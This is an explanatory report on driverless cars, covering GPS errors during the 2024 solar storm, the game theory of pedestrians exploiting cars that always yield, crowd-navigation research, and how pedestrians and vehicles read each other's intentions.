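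Estimates of farmers' total losses vary widely. Griffin and colleagues put them between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion for 12 Midwestern states, depending mainly on how many farms could not plant without GPS, how large their planters were and how much the delay reduced yields. *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) gives an "assumed" $565 million, and MPR News gives more than a billion. All of these figures are modelled losses rather than a count of actual ones, and they appear to come from the work of one economist, Terry Griffin of Kansas State University.

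The tractors were more exposed than a robotaxi would be, partly because they needed centimetre accuracy, while a car in a lane can tolerate errors of tens of centimetres. Farmdoc daily explains that satellite guidance had allowed manufacturers to build wider planters without the mechanical arms that used to mark the next row, so farmers had lost their old way of steering straight. MPR News spoke to a farmer whose John Deere had no manual setting for planting. An open field also has few kerbs or poles that a machine could match to a map. Farmdoc daily mentions that developers of next-generation farm robots are turning to machine vision, partly to avoid GPS outages.

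### How a car finds its lane without satellites

A robotaxi with lidar can mostly do without satellites, because it matches its surroundings to a stored map and tracks its own movement between matches. The software shifts the current lidar scan around the map in small steps until the two line up. Satellites are useful mainly at startup, when the car has to work out which street it is on. Waymo's safety report says its cars compare their sensor data with their maps rather than relying on GPS.

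A car that loses satellite signals can't get far without a map to match. If its position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance it drives, it uses up the 75-centimetre margin after 75 metres. That may get it through a short underpass, but a solar storm lasts for hours.

A wrong position reported as accurate is more dangerous than no position, because the car may steer smoothly into the next lane when it could otherwise have slowed down and stopped. Whether this happens depends on how much weight the software gives the satellite position. A standard method weights each source by the inverse square of its reported error. Suppose map matching is accurate to 10 centimetres and the satellite position is off by 10 metres. If the satellite receiver reports an accuracy of 1 metre, the map position gets 100 times the weight of the satellite position, and the combined estimate moves by only about 10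 centimetres. If the receiver wrongly reports an accuracy of 10 centimetres, both get equal weight and the estimate moves by 5 metres.

A well-designed system would also discard a satellite reading that disagrees this badly with the map. That check is weaker when the lidar has little to match, for example on an open road or in heavy snow, and when the satellite error grows slowly. *Drift with Devil* (2020), by Shen, Won and colleagues, used recorded drives to test simulated false GPS signals against localisation software from Baidu's Apollo project, which combines satellite, lidar and motion-sensor data. By waiting for moments when the other sources were uncertain, an attacker could shift the estimated position far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. A storm would coincide with such moments only by chance, so it should have this effect far less often. But the experiment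 shows that lidar is not enough protection if the software relies too heavily on satellite readings.

Other designs depend on satellites to different degrees. Tesla's cars steer by what their cameras detect, so a wrong satellite position would probably make them miss a turn rather than leave their lane. General Motors' Super Cruise combines cameras with a detailed map and corrected satellite positions, but a human driver supervises it and can take over. The driverless vehicles that depend most on satellites tend to work in open places such as mines and fields.

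### Did either storm affect a driverless car?

There is no public record of a driverless car malfunctioning in either storm. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix in May 2024, when GPS errors in the Southwest reached 10 to 20 metres. By November 2025 it had about 3,000 cars. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, says it saw far fewer media reports of trouble from other industries than from farming.

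The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no large group of cars stopped or left their lanes, since passengers and other drivers would have noticed. Smaller effects, such as a car pausing for a minute or dropping a passenger on the wrong side of the street, could easily have gone unreported. Waymo presumably has the data to settle the question. If its cars log both the satellite position and the position from the map, comparing them on those days would show how large the errors were and whether the software ignored them.

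### Power cuts and lost clocks

A storm can also affect driverless cars through the electricity grid. Changes in the Earth's magnetic field drive currents through long transmission lines, which can overload transformers or trip safety equipment. In March 1989 a storm blacked out the Canadian province of Québec for about nine hours. According to Griffin and colleagues, the North American grid held up reasonably well in May 2024, after nearly 35 years in which the industry had developed plans for severe storms.

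A grid failure is probably the most serious effect a solar storm could have on a robotaxi that navigates by lidar and map. Traffic signals and chargers would lose power, and mobile masts would fail as their batteries ran down. Unlike the San Francisco blackout, the failure could hit several cities at once, leaving the operator with far fewer spare agents for each.

Mobile networks also use satellite signals to keep their clocks in step. An error of 10 metres hardly matters for this, because it corresponds to only 33 billionths of a second. Many 5G networks need the clocks in their masts to match to within about 1.5 millionths of a second, or 450 metres. Losing the signal altogether is a bigger problem, but only once the masts' backup clocks have drifted too far, which normally takes hours. Danilchuk and colleagues mention that bad timing signals could also affect electricity networks.

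The "radio blackouts" often mentioned in reports of solar flares are a separate effect. NJIT (2025) reports strong ones over Africa and Europe in November 2025, but they mainly affect the shortwave radio that ships and aircraft use, not mobile phones.

### How likely is it, and how much warning would there be?

The usual worst-case example is the Carrington event of 1859, a solar storm that knocked out telegraph services. Estimates of the chance of a similar storm within a decade range from less than 1% to 12%.

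| Estimate | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Riley (2012), *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* | about 12% |
| Riley and Love (2017), *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, assuming a power law | 10.3% (0.9% to 18.7%) |
| The same paper, assuming a log-normal distribution | 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%) |
| Moriña and colleagues (2019), *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* | 0.46% to 1.88% |

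The modern record contains no storm of this size, so researchers have to extrapolate from weaker ones. The two middle rows use the same data and differ only in how quickly storms are assumed to become rarer as they get stronger. As with Thinville and Heavyville, we can learn very little about the tail from ordinary experience. Danilchuk and colleagues say that extreme storms are too few and too different from one another to predict satisfactorily.

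Storms like that of May 2024 are more common. According to Danilchuk and colleagues, the main index of storm strength reached its maximum in two storms during the solar cycle that began in 1996, and in none during the next cycle. Including May 2024, there have been at least three such storms in about thirty years, or about one per decade. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about 63%. Because this estimate rests on only three storms, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 95%.

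Weaker storms disturb GPS too. *GPS Positioning Errors in the Contiguous United States During Severe Storms* (Younas, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025) reports that a storm in October 2024 caused fewer and smaller errors than the one in May. Griffin told Klaudt that recent solar cycles had been unusually mild, so operators should not treat the quiet years before 2024 as normal.

Operators would get a vague warning a day or more ahead and a reliable one less than an hour ahead. Forecasters can see an eruption leave the Sun with telescopes, but they can't tell which way the cloud's magnetic field points until the cloud reaches monitoring spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. At the 690 kilometres per second that Danilchuk and colleagues give for May 2024, the cloud takes 36 minutes to travel from the spacecraft to Earth. At 2,000 kilometres per second, which is possible in an extreme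 storm, it takes about 12 minutes.

The warning also has to reach the right people. In May 2024 the US Space Weather Prediction Center alerted airlines and electricity companies, but it wasn't aware of the effect on farmers, according to MPR News. Griffin and colleagues doubt that early warnings would prevent most farm losses, because a farmer can't move the planting season. A robotaxi operator has more options, such as telling its cars to ignore satellite positioning for the day.

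### One storm day

The times in this table are from the storm of 10 May 2024, in US Central time. The second column lists what researchers measured, and the other columns are inferences about three systems in Kansas: a robotaxi with lidar and a map, a driverless vehicle that steers mainly by satellite, and a junction where cars reserve their crossing by radio.

| Time | Measured | Lidar-and-map robotaxi | Satellite-steered vehicle | Cooperative junction |
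|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 am | Solar cloud arrives, positions still normal | Drives normally | Drives normally, but the operator could call it in | Works normally |
| 4:30 pm | Errors in North America rise two to four times | Drives on | May start to drift in its lane | Cars may arrive slightly early or late |
| 5 pm | Kansas station has errors approaching 60 m | Discards the satellite position and drives on | Stops if it detects the error, otherwise leaves its lane | Has to stop granting reservations |
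| Next day | Sudden errors of up to 10 m | Drives on, but may need help after a restart | Should stay parked | Works as a four-way stop |

In this scenario, the robotaxi's worst problem is probably that its passengers' phones could place them across the street from where they are standing. If the grid also failed, the robotaxi would face dark traffic signals and slow replies from remote staff, as in the San Francisco blackout.

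Almost five hours passed between the arrival of the cloud and the sharp rise in errors, long enough to bring most satellite-steered vehicles to a safe place. If nobody did so, every such vehicle in the region would be in trouble within the same hour or two, during the evening rush. According to Live Science, Toshi Nishimura, one of the Boston researchers, expects a Carrington-sized storm to make the signal unusable across the whole continent. For these vehicles, that might be less dangerous than an error of a few metres, because a missing signal is easier to detect.

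Suppose the cars at the junction steer by camera and use satellites only to report their positions and arrival times. Two cars approach at 15 metres per second, one heading east and one heading north, and every receiver in the area places its car 10 metres too far east. The eastbound car is then 10 metres further from the junction than it reports, so it arrives 0.67 seconds late, while the northbound car arrives on time. If the intersection manager had scheduled them half a second apart, they could collide, even though both receivers had the same error and every message arrived.

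The junction manager could detect positioning errors with the method the Boston researchers used to measure the storm. A receiver bolted to a traffic light pole does not move, so if its measured position shifts by half a metre, the manager can stop granting reservations and make every car halt at the line. Cars already inside the junction would still have to rely on their own sensors to avoid each other.

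## Do pedestrians take advantage of cars that always give way?

Some pedestrians do, but the effect looks small so far. In European trials of driverless minibuses, a few people learned that the vehicles stopped for anyone in front of them and began stepping out on purpose. This happened about once every three hours. Planners have predicted that pedestrians will bring city-centre traffic to a halt. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but it applies to fewer streets than they suggest. The game-theoretic solution is for cars to very occasionally not stop, which is hard to defend.

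### The crosswalk game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian who steps out saves time if the driver stops, but may die if the driver doesn't. In most American cities, pedestrians let the car go first even at crosswalks where the law gives them priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They would no longer have that reason to wait if the car reliably stopped.

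Suppose a pedestrian loses d seconds by waiting, and being hit is as bad for her as losing C seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability p, her expected loss from stepping out is pC seconds, so stepping out is better than waiting whenever p is below d/C. If d is 10 seconds and C is 1,000,000 seconds (about eleven and a half days), the threshold is 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian who makes this calculation will wait if more than one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, but she has no reason to wait for a car that always stops.

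The number is the same when the car and the pedestrian choose at the same moment. Suppose each either keeps going or yields. Whoever yields loses d, whatever the other does, and both lose C if neither yields. If the car keeps going with probability q, the pedestrian loses qC on average by going and d by yielding. She will leave her choice to chance only if these losses are equal, so q = d/C. By symmetry she also keeps going with probability d/C, and they collide once in ten billion encounters.

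This game has two other equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always yields. Programming a car to yield every time selects the one that favours the pedestrian. But the mixed equilibrium is no better for the car, which still loses 10 seconds per encounter on average, because its expected loss is the same whether it goes or yields. A small chance of not stopping helps the car only if the pedestrian knows about it beforehand and waits on the kerb because of it.

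### What the argument assumes

A self-driving car needs room to brake, as Millard-Ball (2016) says in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 15 metres, so even a perfect driving system will hit someone who steps out closer than that.

To take advantage of cars that always give way, pedestrians also have to be able to recognise them, or human drivers have to be rare, as Millard-Ball concedes in TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. If people can't tell the cars apart and one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, stepping out is worthwhile, given the costs above, only once humans drive less than 1% of the traffic. Most robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, but somebody who steps out in front of one may be hit by a human-driven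 van in the next lane.

Bolder crossing does not necessarily lead to more injuries. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters between a vehicle and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. As the share of driverless vehicles rose, cyclists rode across more often but collisions became rarer. This result follows almost directly from their assumption that driverless vehicles always stop, and they invented the payoffs. The simulation therefore mainly shows that the two trends can occur together.

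Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three possible outcomes that Millard-Ball describes for cities. People on foot might take over city centres, with cars dropping passengers at the edge. Governments might protect traffic with fences, barriers and fines for jaywalking. Or commuters might go back to driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians give way. David Fields, a transport planner quoted by UC Santa Cruz, thought a vehicle could end up completely stopped in places such as lower Manhattan or the French Quarter of New Orleans.

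A pedestrian who walks onto a marked crosswalk and expects an autonomous car to stop is hardly taking advantage of it. She already has the right to cross there, although human drivers often don't give way.

### How many people does it take to stop a car?

Fields was probably right to name such crowded places. Suppose people step into a car's path at random moments, at an average rate of λ per second, and the car moves only when it has a clear gap of g seconds. Its average wait is

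(e^(λg) − 1)/λ − g

seconds. The table uses a gap of 5 seconds.

| People stepping out per minute | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 seconds |
| 30 | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 142 seconds |

A car that always gives way loses almost no time on a residential street, but it could wait more than two minutes outside a busy station. Because the wait rises steeply with the number of pedestrians, it drops sharply if some of them let the car go first. With 60 pedestrians, the average wait falls from 142 seconds to 17 if half of them do so.

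Robots in crowds had this problem well before robotaxis did. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe once its surroundings are complex enough. Uncertainty about how pedestrians will move is one cause. If the estimate of a pedestrian's speed can be off by half a metre per second, her predicted position four seconds ahead can be off by two metres, and the possible positions of a few such pedestrians can fill a corridor.

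*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows every person's path. People walking shoulder to shoulder may leave no gap, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to stop or make a wide detour. One robot in a university cafeteria hit the wall while trying to make way for people. Humans get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman's planner predicted all the paths jointly, including how each person would move aside slightly for the robot.

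A study tested robot planners in 488 cafeteria runs at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Later writers use the same name for the situation Millard-Ball describes, in which the robot stands still because people have learned they can push in front of it. Trautman's remedy is weaker in this situation because it relies on people making room. A car that counts on a pedestrian to step aside also needs a way to stop when she doesn't.

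### Sequential Chicken

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, turn the crosswalk game into a series of small decisions that a car could make in real time. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the two paths into squares. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both do better by getting past the crossing point quickly, but both receive a large penalty if they reach it together. The program solves the game backwards, using the value of each later position as the payoff for the turn before it.

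When the car and the pedestrian are far apart, each will probably go fast, because the other still has plenty of time to give way. As they get closer, each one's chance of slowing down rises towards one half. Neither can stop in this model, so they collide if both make the same choice at the last turn that matters. Since neither knows what the other will do, the best each can do is in effect to toss a coin. Once one has slowed and the other hasn't, the contest is over and the one in front passes first.

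Fox and colleagues conclude that when a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both must include some chance of a collision. They see this as a reason to look for other signals. Camara and Fox (2022) infer in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a car may need a credible threat of hitting pedestrians, or of imposing some lesser penalty on them, to make progress.

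The theory is less settled about unequal players. Camara and Fox write that the weaker side yields more often. In a later paper from the same group, the car yields less often while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. The one-shot game above gives a third result. In that game, the car's chance of going is the pedestrian's d divided by her C, so the car should go less often if a collision becomes worse for her.

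### A threat deters only those who calculate

Children, drunk people and people absorbed in their phones sometimes walk into the road regardless of what a car might do. If cars fail to stop for 1 in 100,000 of them, they will hit about ten people in a million such encounters.

Assuming that collisions do more harm doesn't remove the difficulty. If a collision is a hundred times worse, the car can carry out its threat a hundred times less often, but the expected harm per encounter is still d/C × C = d, or 10 seconds. The threat therefore replaces the car's short wait with an equal expected loss for the people who ignore the threat, and that loss falls on the few who are badly hurt.

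Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. Suppose they had followed a policy of not stopping for 1 in 100,000 people who walked out in front of them, and that someone still walked out once every 100 miles (an invented figure). The cars would have met about 2.7 million such people and hit about 27 more pedestrians. The total would still be well below the 93 injury crashes expected of average human drivers, but the company would have decided in advance to let about 27 of the collisions happen.

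Even attentive adults don't calculate exactly. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models people who usually pick the better option but sometimes the worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is its expected payoff and λ now measures how precisely the person chooses. Suppose a car doubles its threat to 2 in 100,000, so that a pedestrian loses 20 seconds on average by stepping out and 10 by waiting. If λ is 0.1 per second, 27% of people still step out. Reducing that to 1% would take a threat of nearly 6 in 100,000.

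People would also have trouble learning that the threat exists. Somebody who crossed in front of a driverless car five times a day would see it carried out once every 55 years on average. Most people would learn of it from news reports about the victims or from the company announcing the policy, and it is hard to imagine a regulator allowing the policy to continue in either case.

### Twenty-seven people and a very slow car

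*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested Sequential Chicken with a real car, a small one-passenger model. The car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second (0.7 km/h) towards a point where its path crossed a volunteer's. Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each. They had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to between a quarter and a third of their normal walking speed.

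Every half second, if the car and the pedestrian were on course to meet, the car either kept its speed or halved it, following the model's strategy with a collision penalty of 100 seconds. Soni and Fox had removed pedestrians from the images its navigation system used, so it would not stop for them by itself. A passenger held down a switch and could cut the power by letting go. Written instructions told the volunteers that the passenger would do this if they were in danger, and that they would then count as "dead" and fail the crossing.

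Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were contested. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the car in 43%. These percentages are weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the results towards an even split. The 572 data points come from only 540 crossings by 27 people, so they are not all separate encounters.

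Hardly any pedestrians had slowed down to yield when they were 4 metres from the crossing point, but almost all had by the time they reached it, unless the car yielded first. The model's curve fitted this closely, and it fitted best with a collision penalty of only 3 seconds. The fit was worse in the last metre, where the model predicted that about half of the remaining pedestrians would yield, but nearly all of them did.

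Nobody would accept a real road collision to save 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers knew the car was too slow to hurt them and that the passenger would intervene. At 30 km/h, the same car would have about 1,700 times as much kinetic energy. The 3-second value may also reflect something other than injury, since the model counts a near miss in the same square as a collision. Using this value in a road car would be dangerous. In the one-shot game, a car programmed to treat a collision as equivalent to a 3-second delay would never give way if yielding took 10 seconds.

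The experiment shows that people will often let a slow vehicle go first if it sometimes pushes on, and that a simple model can describe when they will. It doesn't show how much difference the pushing on made, because the volunteers never faced a car that always stopped. The passenger had to cut the power three times, and each time the volunteer had been testing him on purpose. All said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard, which is a small example of the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted.

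### Can discomfort replace injury?

If the volunteers gave way to avoid an uncomfortably close car, a driverless car might be able to discourage pedestrians from pushing in by edging close to them, without risking injury. At 5 km/h, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, stops in about half a metre, so it could creep to within a metre of someone without touching them. At 30 km/h it would need about 10 metres, so the method suits only very low speeds.

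Discomfort is a weak deterrent, though. Suppose a pedestrian dislikes a close approach as much as losing 3 seconds. To make her willing to wait 1 second, the car has to approach closely in one encounter out of three. If the wait is 10 seconds, she would rather put up with a close approach every time than wait. A more frightening approach would deter more people but leave less room for error.

People who don't respond to the threat would be frightened but not injured, which is far better than ten people being hit. But the fright would be worst for those who can't hurry, such as an old man with a walking frame, or who misread the car. It could also make some people avoid crossing there.

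### What people do on real streets

The minibus figure comes from Camara and colleagues (2021), who cite *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* by Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues. That study analysed 22 hours of video from the CityMobil2 demonstrations in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. According to Camara and colleagues, people started stepping out deliberately after watching the minibuses for a few days.

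If the rate of once every three hours comes from those 22 hours, it is based on about seven incidents. With so few, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from once every hour and a half to once every eight hours. In any case, the minibuses lost only about 0.1% of their time if each incident caused a 10-second stop. The behaviour might grow as more people learn that the minibuses give way, or fade once it stops being a novelty.

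Robotaxis offer a much larger test, but companies don't publish how often people step out in front of their cars on purpose. Waymo's roughly 51,000 rides a day in California rule out widespread freezing, but small delays could still happen regularly, and passengers might put them down to ordinary traffic. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) examines how people expect their crossing to change, but surveys can't fill this gap because people may behave differently at the kerb than they expect to.

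Deliberate obstruction is better known because people have filmed it. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets to protest against the companies' expansion. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

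These cases need a different remedy from jaywalking. A pedestrian in the crosswalk game wants to save 10 seconds, but somebody blocking a car wants to delay it, so a small chance of being hit may not deter him. A car that carried out the threat could also injure a protester or inflame a crowd. A trapped passenger needs remote staff to notice and call the police quickly, and needs the car to be able to back away. The car's cameras probably deter some harassment, although they evidently didn't stop these men. Avoiding streets where a crowd has gathered is safer than any manoeuvre once the car is surrounded.

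### Driving more assertively

Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive, because overly cautious ones held up traffic and were harder for other drivers to predict. A more assertive car can still stop for anyone in its path. For example, it can set off as soon as a pedestrian is out of the way, without waiting for them to reach the far kerb, and it can keep moving past someone who is standing still, provided it could stop if they stepped out.

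Such changes can save a lot of time. By the waiting formula, with 30 people a minute stepping out, a car that accepts a gap of 4 seconds instead of 5 waits about 9 seconds on average instead of 17. But the safety margin is then a second shorter, and a pedestrian walks about 1.4 metres in that time. The extra second may prevent a collision if she stumbles or turns back for a dropped bag.

Critics of assertive driving can fairly object that caution is a large part of why these cars are safer than human drivers. The crash record shows no sign of harm so far, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes with pedestrians has held steady as its mileage has grown. But seven crashes are too few to reveal a modest deterioration, and the figures don't include near misses or frightened pedestrians. Outsiders also can't check exactly what Waymo changed or when.

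Some assertiveness from autonomous cars therefore seems reasonable where it only removes hesitation that benefits nobody. It is much harder to justify when it is meant to make pedestrians doubt that the car will stop. People who cross slowly and have never been able to rely on drivers would then lose the ability to count on a car stopping.

### Fines, fences and slower cars

A fine can deter pedestrians who weigh the gain from jaywalking, without injuring those who don't. If a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, saving 10 seconds is worth about 6 cents to her, so a $100 fine would cancel the average gain even if only one jaywalker in 1,800 had to pay it. Driverless cars already have cameras that could identify her, but using them that way would make every robotaxi part of a police surveillance system. California has moved toward less enforcement, and since 2023 its police may stop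 a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision.

In Michieli and Badia's model, a fine persuades cyclists to wait for a driverless car only because the model also raises the value of waiting. In their original game, riding across in front of a car that stops is worth 20 points to the cyclist, and waiting while it stops is worth 3. The new version subtracts a fine of 15 from riding across, leaving 5, and raises the value of waiting to 15. With the fine alone, riding across would still be worth more than waiting, by 5 points to 3.

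Fences work on everyone, including children and people who are not paying attention, but they make walking slower and less pleasant for people who were crossing safely. Millard-Ball instead prefers streets modelled on the Dutch woonerf, where people and cars share the space and the cars move slowly. Such streets become more practical if most vehicles reliably give way. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* also favours using proven street design to make encounters safer.

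Accepting slower cars is the easiest answer on most streets, because when ten people cross a minute, cars are delayed by less than 3 seconds on average. At 60 people a minute, a car that always yields gets a 5-second gap only about once every two and a half minutes, so the street is in effect pedestrian-only. A traffic light that gives each side half of every minute would cut the average wait to 7.5 seconds for both cars and pedestrians, if people obeyed it. But the 60 pedestrians would wait a combined 450 seconds every minute. The light is probably worth that delay on a main bus route but not on a shopping street.

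## How do people on foot and driverless cars misread each other?

A pedestrian may think a car is stopping when it isn't, or the car's software may predict that she will wait when she is about to cross. People judge a car mainly by how it moves, so an empty driver's seat confuses them less than one might expect. Predicting what a pedestrian will do is harder than predicting what a car will do, because people change their minds and may be out of the car's view until the last second.

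### What pedestrians go by

A pedestrian deciding whether to cross mostly watches how far away a car is, how fast it is coming and whether it is slowing down. Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters at six places in three European countries for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021). Drivers seldom honked or flashed their headlights, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire afterwards also said they relied more on the vehicle's behaviour than on signals from its driver.

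Pedestrians mostly can't make eye contact with drivers before crossing, according to *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), though many believe they do. In typical light, more than 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, while crossing a two-lane street takes about 5 seconds. A pedestrian who wants to cross ahead of a moving car therefore has to decide before she can see the driver's face. Eye contact is more useful once the car has slowed to a crawl or stopped, and pedestrians lose that cue when the driver's seat is empty.

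Judging speed by eye is also unreliable, especially for children. A car of width w, approaching at speed v from a distance D, grows in the pedestrian's field of view at about wv/D² radians per second. If the car is t seconds away, D equals vt and the rate is w/(vt²), so when two cars are the same number of seconds away, the faster one seems to grow more slowly. A car 1.8 metres wide and 5 seconds away grows by 0.46 degrees per second at 20 mph, but by only 0.23 at 40 mph. Wann, Poulter and Purcell (2011) measured how well children detect this growth, and concluded that they may not notice a car approaching faster than 20 mph.

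### Cars with hidden drivers

Before there were many driverless cars to study, researchers made ordinary cars look empty. In *Ghost driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and drove past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The pedestrians reported seeing no driver but dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. That would have unsettled people even if they had seen a driver.

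A Dutch experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues, 2018), put a fake driver behind the wheel, sometimes reading a newspaper, while the passenger drove with a joystick. On a closed road, 24 volunteers each faced 20 scenarios, some with an ordinary attentive driver. The smallest gap they would cross in and how stressed they felt did not differ significantly between the fake and ordinary drivers. Most volunteers noticed the cars' unusual appearance and said it had influenced them, so either they were wrong about their own behaviour or the effect was too small to detect with 24 people.

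Both experiments studied people who were new to driverless cars. Residents of San Francisco and Phoenix now see robotaxis every day and can learn habits that would not appear in a first encounter. They will apply some of those habits to the wrong vehicle. Someone who has learned how Waymo's cars brake may expect the same of a Tesla, which runs different software. A driverless Tesla Model Y also looks much like one that its owner is driving.

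### Lights, words and projected crossings

Designers have proposed many ways for a car to signal what it will do next, including light strips, written messages and crossings projected onto the road. Mercedes-Benz showed a concept car with a projected zebra crossing in 2015. Engineers call these devices external human-machine interfaces.

Signals on driverless cars that light up when the car is giving way can speed up crossing, but people may trust them too much. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 crossing decisions in a room-sized simulator. People crossed earlier when the signal came on a second before the car began to brake than when it came on a second after. The researchers then made the signal light up on a car that did not slow down. The first time this happened, about a third of the participants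 walked into the road.

The result shows how a reliable signal could make crossing less safe, although nobody was in danger in the simulator and some participants would presumably have been more careful on a street. Suppose a signal is wrong once in 10,000 crossings. If pedestrians also check the car's movement and catch 99% of the errors, one crossing in a million goes wrong. If they look less after years of correct signals and catch only half the errors, one crossing in 20,000 goes wrong.

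A correct message can also mislead. "Safe to cross" applies only to the car displaying it, and a van in the next lane may not stop. The wrong person may also see the message, such as a cyclist waiting behind the pedestrian it was meant for. A message about the car, such as "stopping", is safer than an instruction because it leaves the decision to the pedestrian. But if each company chose its own colours for these signals, people would have to learn a different code for every make.

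A car can instead signal by movement alone. Suppose a car at 30 mph is 40 metres from a crosswalk. It can stop there by braking immediately at a steady 2.3 metres per second squared, or it can continue for 20 metres and then brake twice as hard. For the first 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian can't distinguish the late-braking car from one that isn't going to stop. Braking early takes about 1.5 seconds longer, but pedestrians don't have to learn a code, because they already read braking in every other vehicle. The signal also can't contradict what the car is doing, although the car may still change its speed a moment later.

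Pedestrians can infer less from a car's movement once it has stopped. A stationary robotaxi may be waiting for the pedestrian, for a passenger or for an answer from remote staff, and it looks the same in all three cases. A light showing that the car will stay where it is would be useful, provided the car does stay until the pedestrian has crossed.

Blind pedestrians can't see the light, and they can notice the early braking only if they hear it. Electric cars are quiet at low speeds, and US rules require them to make an artificial sound up to about 19 mph. Pedestrians can tell from that sound that a car is there, but not that it has stopped for anyone. A spoken message might tell them, though on a busy street they may not know which car it came from or whom it was for. Deaf pedestrians won't hear it, so a car needs more than one kind of signal to serve both groups.

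A wheelchair user's head is about as high as a nine-year-old's, so a parked car can block the view between them and traffic. Wheelchair users can also be left out of research. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), a review of methods for predicting pedestrian behaviour, defines a pedestrian as somebody who walks by their own power, which excludes people in wheelchairs.

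### Guessing what a person will do

Given a pedestrian's destination, software can predict their path well. According to Camara and colleagues, people set off in the direction they are already facing and curve gradually towards their goal. They go round obstacles and tend to stop at the edge of a road. On a real street the destination is rarely known, so many methods infer it from the person's path so far. In 2020 the psychological and social side of walking was still an open research problem. Machine learning worked well for detecting people but less well for predicting their movements, partly because there were fewer labelled examples to train on.

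A prediction can be right on average and still wrong for the person in front of the car. Suppose 5% of the people standing at a certain kerb step out in front of traffic. One woman leans forward, as 60% of those who step out do beforehand, but so do 10% of those who wait. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that she steps out is now

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

A forecast that a pedestrian has a 24% chance of stepping out is perfectly calibrated if 24 of every 100 such pedestrians do. A planner that acts only on the most likely outcome would still drive on as if all 100 were going to wait, and would be wrong about 24 of them.

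Averaging pedestrians' predicted positions can mislead a driverless car. If half of them will walk into the road at 1.4 metres per second and half will stay put, their average position after two seconds is 1.4 metres into the road, where none of them will be. Walking speeds also differ. If 90 people in 100 cross at 1.4 metres per second and the other 10 at half that speed, someone walking at the average speed crosses a seven-metre road in 5.3 seconds. By then, a slow walker has only just entered the far lane. A model that fits the whole population well can therefore fail in the same way every time for old people who walk slowly, with little effect on its average score.

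If each of four friends has an independent 5% chance of stepping into the road, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. If they always move together, the chance is only 5%, but all four would be in the road. The expected number of people in the road is 0.2 in both cases, so a planner that uses only that number can't distinguish them.

People also change their minds in response to the car. Suppose a woman at the kerb has decided to wait. The car slows down in case she crosses, she takes this as an invitation and steps off, and the car has in effect caused the crossing it predicted. If she then hesitates and the car creeps forward, she may step back just as it stops again. Camara and colleagues wrote that models that account for the car's own influence on pedestrians were still at an early stage.

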